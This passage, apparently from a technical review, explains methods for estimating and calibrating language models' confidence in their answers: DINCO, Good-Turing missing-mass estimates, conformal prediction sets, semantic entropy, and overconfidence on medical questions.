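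Generated answers often overlap, so DINCO gives each one two weights. A small language model, trained to judge whether one statement implies or contradicts another, supplies both. The uniqueness weight is lower when other answers on the list mean the same thing, so two equivalent answers count as half each. The contradiction weight is close to 1 if an alternative contradicts the main answer and close to 0 if it doesn't. With v₀ for the confidence in the main answer, and vᵢ, uᵢ and kᵢ for the confidence, uniqueness and contradiction of alternative i,

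normalised confidence = v₀ / max(1, v₀ + Σᵢ vᵢ uᵢ kᵢ).

In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked what Carla keeps in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*. It answered "A gun" and gave that answer a P(True) of 1.00. Beam search produced nine alternatives.

| Alternative | P(True) | Uniqueness | Contradiction | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A stash of drugs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
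| A set of keys | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A jar of spiders | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A jar of honey | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A pair of binoculars | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Together with the 1.00 for "A gun", the sum is 5.91 before rounding. Normalised confidence is 1.00/5.91, or 0.17. The model had accepted a bomb, drugs and pickles as readily as the gun, so its original confidence meant little. (The answer in the key is "A machine gun", and Wang and Stengel-Eskin mention this question as one where it is unclear whether "A gun" is specific enough.)

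The max in the formula keeps the divisor from falling below 1. Suppose a model gives its main answer 0.40 and the alternatives 0.10 in total. Dividing by the sum, 0.50, would double the confidence to 0.80. But a low sum may mean that the list lacks an answer the model would accept, so DINCO leaves the 0.40 unchanged.

The last step averages normalised confidence with agreement among samples, because the answer a model is most likely to write is often not the one it rates highest. The two answers were the same for only 592 of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Agreement is the share of all the answers, including the main one, that match the main answer. If two of five further samples were also "A gun", agreement would be 3/6, or 0.50, and averaging it with the normalised confidence of 0.17 would give a final confidence of about 0.33.

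### Results on general and biomedical questions

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested DINCO, using five alternatives and five samples, on about 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and BioASQ, a set of questions from biomedical experts. The table gives the ECE for each method, where "normalised" means DINCO without the agreement part.

| Set and model | P(True) | Text probability | Agreement | Normalised | DINCO |
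|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.104 | 0.233 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 | 0.243 | 0.065 | 0.168 | 0.044 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 | 0.252 | 0.303 | 0.218 | 0.121 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.236 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B | 0.153 | 0.113 | 0.129 | 0.194 | 0.065 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.263 | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
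| SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.098 | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.088 |
| BioASQ, Qwen3-32B | 0.255 | 0.215 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.071 |

DINCO had the lowest ECE in every row except the first, which is for Qwen3-1.7B. In that row, adding agreement made the normalised confidence worse calibrated, and the plain text probability was also better calibrated than DINCO.

These gains did not come from revealing the correct answer, unlike those in Chhikara's experiment with added options. Normalising can only lower confidence, so AUROC is a better test than ECE of whether the alternatives carry information about the question. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.82 with P(True) and 0.88 with DINCO. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, DINCO raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.79, but text probability alone reached 0.80. On BioASQ, DINCO raised AUROC only from 0.80 to 0.82, so most of the benefit there was more realistic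 confidence rather than better ranking.

The method depends on asking about each alternative separately. A model that sees them together can make its confidences add up to 1 by simple arithmetic, and the sum then no longer shows whether it would accept them all. When GPT-4.1 gave ten guesses with probabilities in a single reply, its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.338. Removing the weights raised the ECE of normalised confidence for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA from 0.171 to 0.358, because answers that meant the same thing were counted several times.

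In that setting, DINCO took 32% more computation than agreement among ten samples. A version that prompts for the confidence immediately after each generated alternative took only 10% more. Using the extra computation to draw more samples was less effective, because agreement among 100 samples was still less well calibrated than DINCO with ten calls.

Results were weaker without access to token probabilities, when the researchers had to prompt the model for a list of alternatives and use confidence stated as a percentage. On SimpleQA, this version had an AUROC of 0.61 for GPT-4.1 and 0.70 for Gemini, while simple agreement among repeated samples reached 0.75 for both. With text-only access, repeated sampling would therefore have been a better way to decide which answers to check.

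### Are the alternatives complete and equally biased?

The Mufti question shows that when the list is incomplete, the confidence DINCO reports depends on where the list stops. In the text-only version, GPT-4.1 answered 2 years with a confidence of 100%, and gave each of the other numbers up to 10 either 80% or 100%. The sum was 9.56, which reduced the confidence in 2 to 0.10. With only the first five alternatives, the sum would have been about 5.8 and the confidence 0.17. If the list had continued to 30 and the model had given those numbers similar confidence, the confidence in 2 would have been about 0.03. Lowering the confidence in 2 was right, since the correct answer is 3.

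Even a complete list of wrong answers would not correct a firm misconception. Suppose a model accepts Sydney as the capital of Australia with a confidence of 0.95 and rejects every other city. Its confidences sum to nearly 1, so normalising them changes almost nothing. Repeated samples will also agree on Sydney, and DINCO will assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The method works when a model is wrong because it knows too little about the question and accepts too many of the candidate answers.

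Wang and Stengel-Eskin found some evidence that this is common. They added up Qwen3-8B's confidence in ten answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, using the weights to avoid counting answers twice. Both the mean and the median total were higher for questions the model answered incorrectly. But many of those questions had totals near zero, so suggestibility cannot explain all the errors.

The assumption of equal bias fails in at least one of their examples. Qwen3-8B claimed, with a confidence of 0.49, that the actress Kalki Koechlin played Nandini in the film *Chandni Chowk to China*. The model gave 0.07 to an alternative saying that she played Chandni, and 1.00 to the same alternative with stray asterisks around some of the words. The uniqueness weight halved both scores, which brought the sum to 1.48 and the confidence in the original claim to 0.33. Without the version with asterisks,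 the sum would have been about 1.01 and the confidence 0.48.

Questions about invented events could test this assumption more systematically. Kirchenbauer and colleagues identified questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the invented documents. A model that has never seen those documents has no knowledge favouring one answer over another. If the alternatives are also equally plausible and the assumption of equal bias holds, the model should give them all about the same confidence. Large differences would show how far the assumption is from the truth.

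## Estimating the probability of answers that are on no list

No matter how an evaluator builds a list, the model may give answers that are missing from it. The evaluator can estimate their total probability without finding them, from how often the answers collected so far repeat.

### Counting the answers that appear once

Suppose a model answers the paracetamol question 20 times without options, and an evaluator groups the replies by meaning.

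| Answer | Times given |
|---|---|
| Acetylcysteine | 9 |
| Methionine | 4 |
| Activated charcoal | 2 |
| Naloxone, glutathione, cysteamine, vitamin C, haemodialysis | 1 each |

The missing mass is the probability that the next answer differs from all the answers so far. The Good-Turing method estimates it as the share of samples whose answer occurs exactly once, which here is 5/20, or 0.25.

This works because we can compare each of the 20 answers with the other 19. Only the five that appear once have no match, so an answer that follows 19 others is new about a quarter of the time. The next answer will follow 20 others, so its chance of being new is slightly lower, by at most 1/20 on average.

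I. J. Good published the method in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where the Allies broke enemy codes.

The Good-Turing estimate can also detect probability spread over many rare answers. In the example about the study with 1,000 answers per question, 30,000 obscure names held 0.30 of the probability in total. A run of 1,000 samples would include about 300 of those names, nearly all only once, so the estimate would be close to 0.30.

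The number of different answers still missing is much harder to estimate. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives a formula based on Good-Turing, kn/(n − f₁), where k is the number of groups found, n is the number of samples and f₁ is the number of answers that appeared only once. For the paracetamol question, this is 8 × 20/15, or about 11 answers, three of them still unseen. For the obscure names, it would give a little over 400 instead of 30,000.

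The method assumes that the samples are independent draws from the same prompt and settings. The estimate also depends on how the answers are grouped. If the nine acetylcysteine answers included one "NAC" and one "N-acetylcysteine", grouping by exact wording would create two more answers that appear only once and raise the estimate from 0.25 to 0.35. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) treats its estimates as upper bounds because its grouping does not merge paraphrases.

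### How large the error can be

With only 20 samples, replacing one can change the estimate by 0.10. If the model had answered "naloxone" a second time instead of "glutathione", three answers would have appeared exactly once, rather than five, and the estimate would have fallen to 0.15.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restate a bound on the error that holds for every possible distribution of answers. With N samples and a probability of at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true missing mass by at most

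1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N).

For 95% confidence, γ is 0.05:

| Samples | Largest error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 |

An estimate of a probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so the bound for 20 samples is uninformative. With 1,000 samples, an estimate of 0.25 means the missing mass is between 0.09 and 0.41.

The actual error is often smaller, since the bound has to cover the worst case. For example, if a model gives the same answer 20 times in a row, the ordinary binomial calculation shows with 95% confidence that its other answers have a combined probability of at most 0.14.

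The Good-Turing estimate can still be inaccurate when the sample is very small. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. The estimated probability of unseen answers is then 3/3, or 1, which is too high because the three dates it gave have some probability.

The same kind of count, applied to training data, helps explain why models give many different answers to such questions. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The result assumes that the model is calibrated at that stage and that each question has many possible wrong answers.

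### Missing from the samples or missing from the exam

The probability that a model's answer falls outside an exam's printed options differs from the missing mass. In the paracetamol example, the exam lists naloxone, acetylcysteine, flumazenil and atropine. Ten of the 20 answers were acetylcysteine or naloxone, and the other ten were not among the options. The direct estimate of the unlisted probability is therefore 0.50, twice the estimated missing mass.

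The two quantities overlap only partly. Methionine appeared in the samples but is not on the exam. Flumazenil is on the exam but did not appear in any sample, so any probability it has is part of the missing mass.

An evaluator can measure how misleading the exam is from the direct count alone. Acetylcysteine has an estimated open probability of 9/20, or 0.45. Of the eleven wrong answers, one was a listed distractor, so distractor coverage is about 0.09 and closed-list confidence is 9/10, or 0.90. The Good-Turing estimate is of the probability that would still be missing if the evaluator replaced the exam's options with all eight distinct answers from the samples.

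The direct count is also easier to make precise. The 95% interval around an estimate of 0.50 runs from about 0.3 to 0.7 with 20 samples, and from about 0.47 to 0.53 with 1,000.

### Prediction sets that allow for unseen answers

A user who knows the missing mass still does not know which answers to consider. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the correct answer. It requires calibration questions that have known answers and come from the same source as the new questions.

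Suppose an evaluator wants the set to include the correct answer at least 80% of the time, and has nine multiple-choice calibration questions. Each question gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct option. In order, the nine scores are

0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.95.

A new question from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in this order, so the chance that its score is no higher than the eighth score, 0.70, is at least 80%. The evaluator includes in the set every option with a score of 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives the new question's options probabilities of 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

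The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although the sets may then be large. It holds on average over questions, so it does not apply to any particular patient, and it can fail if a hospital's questions differ from the calibration questions.

When a model answers freely, the evaluator can't score every possible reply, and the correct one may not be among the samples. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds a label, "Everything Else", for every answer the model has not yet given. This label resembles "none of the above", but its probability comes from the Good-Turing estimate, not from how likely the model is to choose it.

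A sampled answer has a score of 1 minus its estimated probability, and "Everything Else" has a score of 2 minus the missing mass. In their experiments, Noorani and colleagues scale the shares of the sampled answers so that these and the missing mass add up to 1. In the paracetamol example, the shares have to add up to 0.75:

| Answer | Estimated probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Acetylcysteine | 0.34 | 0.66 |
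| Methionine | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Activated charcoal | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Each single answer | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Everything Else | 0.25 | 1.75 |

If calibration gives a threshold of 0.90, the set consists of acetylcysteine and methionine. "Everything Else" joins the set only if the threshold is at least 1.75. Its score is never below 1, so sampled answers always join before it, and it joins at a lower threshold for questions with a large missing mass. A calibration question whose correct answer never appeared in the samples gets the score of "Everything Else".

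The method also determines when to stop sampling. Each further sample reduces the missing mass by less, on average, than the one before, so sampling should stop when the expected reduction is too small to justify another sample. Noorani and colleagues estimate the reduction as 2N₂/t², where t is the number of samples and N₂ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly twice. Only activated charcoal has appeared twice here, so the next sample should lower the missing mass by about 2/400, or 0.005. They use separate questions to choose the stopping point so that the average number of samples stays within a set limit.

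Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are noisy when there are very few samples. For example, if the first two samples give different answers, N₂ is zero and the estimated benefit of a third sample is also zero, whatever the model would output next.

The method formally guarantees that the set contains either the correct answer or "Everything Else" at least as often as the chosen target. A set with "Everything Else" always counts as a success, so a method could meet any target by adding the label every time. The useful measure is therefore how often a method adds the label to meet its target, with lower rates being better.

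Noorani and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B on arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) and two reasoning tasks: identifying geometric shapes from drawing commands and working out dates. They compared their method, CPQ, with two earlier ones, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, with the same average number of samples for each. The last column below is the success rate minus the share of sets with "Everything Else", which gives the share of questions where the set contained the correct answer without needing the label.

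| Task and target | Method | Success rate | Sets with "Everything Else" | Correct answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 60% | CLM | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| | CPQ | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic, 95% | CLM | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| | CPQ | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Dates, 70% | CLM | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
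| | CPQ | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

CPQ met all three targets and needed "Everything Else" least often. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the earlier methods had no such label until Noorani and colleagues added one. The tests were also small, with 250 or 300 questions each. Most answers were numbers, dates or names of shapes, which are easier to match than diagnoses.

### Confidence from groups of answers

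Many users need a confidence figure for one answer rather than a set. A study published in *Nature* in 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled several answers to a question and put two of them in the same group if each implied the other. Semantic entropy, which Testoni and Calixto also used for their confidence score, measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In its simplest form, with pᵢ for the share of samples in group i, it is

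H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

For 20 answers, H is at most ln 20, or 3.00, and for the paracetamol answers it is 1.66. The study used high entropy to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Its test sets included trivia, biomedical questions and math word problems.

The formula leaves out groups that have not appeared in the samples, so with few samples it tends to underestimate the true entropy. *SENECA* (2026) notes that such methods typically use only about ten samples because generating and grouping answers takes a lot of computation. It corrects the entropy with an estimate of the missing mass, which is the total probability of the unseen groups. In simulations with 72 distributions, it was more accurate than existing estimators for small samples.

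The share of samples in the largest group can be compared directly with accuracy, unlike entropy, which isn't a probability. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use this share to build a calibration measure called Sem-ECE in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. Sem-ECE is the ordinary ECE with confidence taken from groups of free-form answers, and they compute it in two ways.

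Sem₁ picks the most common answer and reports its share of the same samples. This tends to make confidence too high, because an answer may be the most common partly by chance, which also raises its share. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" with a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" with 0.4, and the evaluator takes three samples. One answer must appear at least twice, so confidence is always at least two thirds. It averages 0.76, although the more probable answer has a probability of only 0.6.

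Sem₂ picks the answer from one half of the samples and measures its share in the other half. Luck in the first half doesn't affect that share, so it is an unbiased estimate of the picked answer's probability. The picked answer will sometimes be "Sydney", so over many runs Sem₂ would average 0.53 in this example, below the 0.6 probability of the model's most likely answer. Both biases shrink as the number of samples grows, and they matter most when the top two answers are about equally likely.

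Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large with 50 samples per question. They used SimpleQA, PopQA (questions about often obscure people, places and works) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). GPT-5.4 grouped the answers. The table averages the results over the five models.

| Question set | Accuracy (%) | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, Sem₁ | ECE, Sem₂ |
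|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| PopQA | 44.2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.6 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Sem₂ had a lower ECE than Sem₁ in all 15 combinations of model and question set, and the lowest of the three measures in 12. But the difference from Sem₁ was only 0.006 to 0.020, and Sem₂'s ECE still ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. Removing the bias caused by reusing samples therefore eliminates only a small part of the error. Most of it remains because a model's sampled answers agree with each other far more often than they are correct.

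In the other three combinations, stated confidence had the lowest ECE. Claude Opus 4.6 got 48.2% of the SimpleQA questions right, but its most common answer had an average share of 0.835. Its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy, with an ECE of 0.20 compared with 0.35 for Sem₂. In other cases, stated confidence may have been at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues counted a reply without a readable figure as 100% confident.

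### Medical questions about images

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (visual question answering), used sampled answers to measure the confidence of eight open models on medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. Of the 2,012 questions, 670 asked for yes or no and 1,342 allowed free answers. The models answered each question 20 times, and the small model Qwen3-4B grouped the free answers by meaning. Confidence was the share of answers in the largest group, as in Sem₁.

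All eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models were usually more accurate but not consistently better calibrated. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, had an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 65%.

The table shows results for the three medium-sized models. Calibration error here is a version of ECE that puts the same number of answers in each group, so it is more reliable when most confidence values are close to 1.

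| Model | Error, yes/no | Error, free answers | Error, free answers, rescaled | AUROC, free answers | AUROC with image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Calibration was worse on free answers than on yes-or-no questions. The two formats used different questions, so this result does not isolate the effect of a fixed list, but it is consistent with the comparisons that kept the questions the same.

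Rescaling removed most of the error. Byun and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy on questions with known answers. They fitted separate curves for free answers and yes-or-no questions. The curve lowers confidence without changing the order of the answers, so AUROC stayed the same. A doctor who could check only the least certain tenth of the answers would check the same ones before and after rescaling.

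Changing the order in which answers are ranked by confidence requires new information. Byun and colleagues added a score designed to detect answers that are not based on the image. They computed it from ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered copy. Adding the score raised AUROC on free answers by an average of 7.3 percentage points across the eight models and both ways of measuring confidence. As few as 10 to 25 graded questions were enough to get most of the benefit.

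Grading errors are unlikely to explain the overconfidence. Qwen3-4B also graded the free answers, and Byun and colleagues compared 500 of its decisions with those of two larger models. The three models disagreed on 55 answers, and Qwen3-4B had rejected 26 of these. Accepting all 26 would raise accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. A human expert reviewed 70 decisions on which all three models had agreed and accepted 69 of them.

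### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Repeated samples can agree on a wrong answer, as in the earlier Sydney example. The Good-Turing estimate and semantic entropy are then both 0, and both versions of Sem-ECE use a confidence of 1.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies such cases by comparing a model's main answer with 15 further samples. A wrong answer counts as self-consistent if all 16 mean the same. In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

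They then measured how well several methods separated wrong answers from right ones, using four models and two question sets. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
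| The same, with a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition, since answers that all agree have the lowest possible entropy. P(True) and the probes were also worse at detecting these errors, which is more informative because they do not count repeated answers.

A second model helped because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Asking another model may therefore reveal more than drawing another hundred samples from the first.

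Repeated errors also limit conformal prediction. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked a calibration question, the estimated missing mass is 0 and the question gets the highest possible score, 2. If the target is 90% and more than a tenth of the calibration questions are like this, the threshold becomes 2 and every set includes "Everything Else". The guarantee still holds, but a user can no longer tell from the sets when the list is sufficient.

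Consistency could be a warning sign in medicine for another reason. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied the same concept across related prompts, which is a broader property than repeating an answer to one prompt. In its medical case study, more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after accounting for benchmark performance.

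### Grouping diagnoses and paying for samples

Counting unlisted answers directly requires matching sampled answers to the options. Every other estimate in this section depends on which sampled answers count as the same. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* points out that medical answers may differ only subtly in the diagnosis or treatment they suggest, which makes them hard to group.

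The right way to group sampled answers depends on the question. Suppose 20 samples contain "pneumonia" eight times, "bacterial pneumonia" six times and "pulmonary embolism" six times. Bacterial pneumonia implies pneumonia, but pneumonia can also be viral, so the rule that groups two answers only if each implies the other keeps them separate, and confidence in pneumonia is 0.40. If the question is whether the patient has pneumonia or an embolism, the two pneumonia groups belong together and confidence is 0.70. If the question is whether to prescribe antibiotics, they should stay separate because the difference between them matters.

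Using a language model to group the answers can introduce further errors. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered every question 15 times and then judged which of their own answers were equivalent. A model that confuses two diagnoses might put them in the same group and so appear more certain than it is.

Sampling can also use many tokens. In the medical image study, a short free answer averaged about 7 tokens and an answer with written reasoning about 145. Ten short answers therefore use fewer tokens than two replies with a stated confidence, which take about 40 each. But bringing the Good-Turing error bound down to 0.16 requires 1,000 samples. If the model writes out its reasoning, those samples would take about 145,000 tokens for one question and about 184 million for the 1,273 questions from MedQA.

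An evaluator who only wants to know the average probability of unlisted answers across an exam needs far fewer samples per question. Twenty samples for each of the 1,273 questions would give 25,460 answers. The estimate for any one question would still be rough, but the sampling error in the average would be less than one percentage point.
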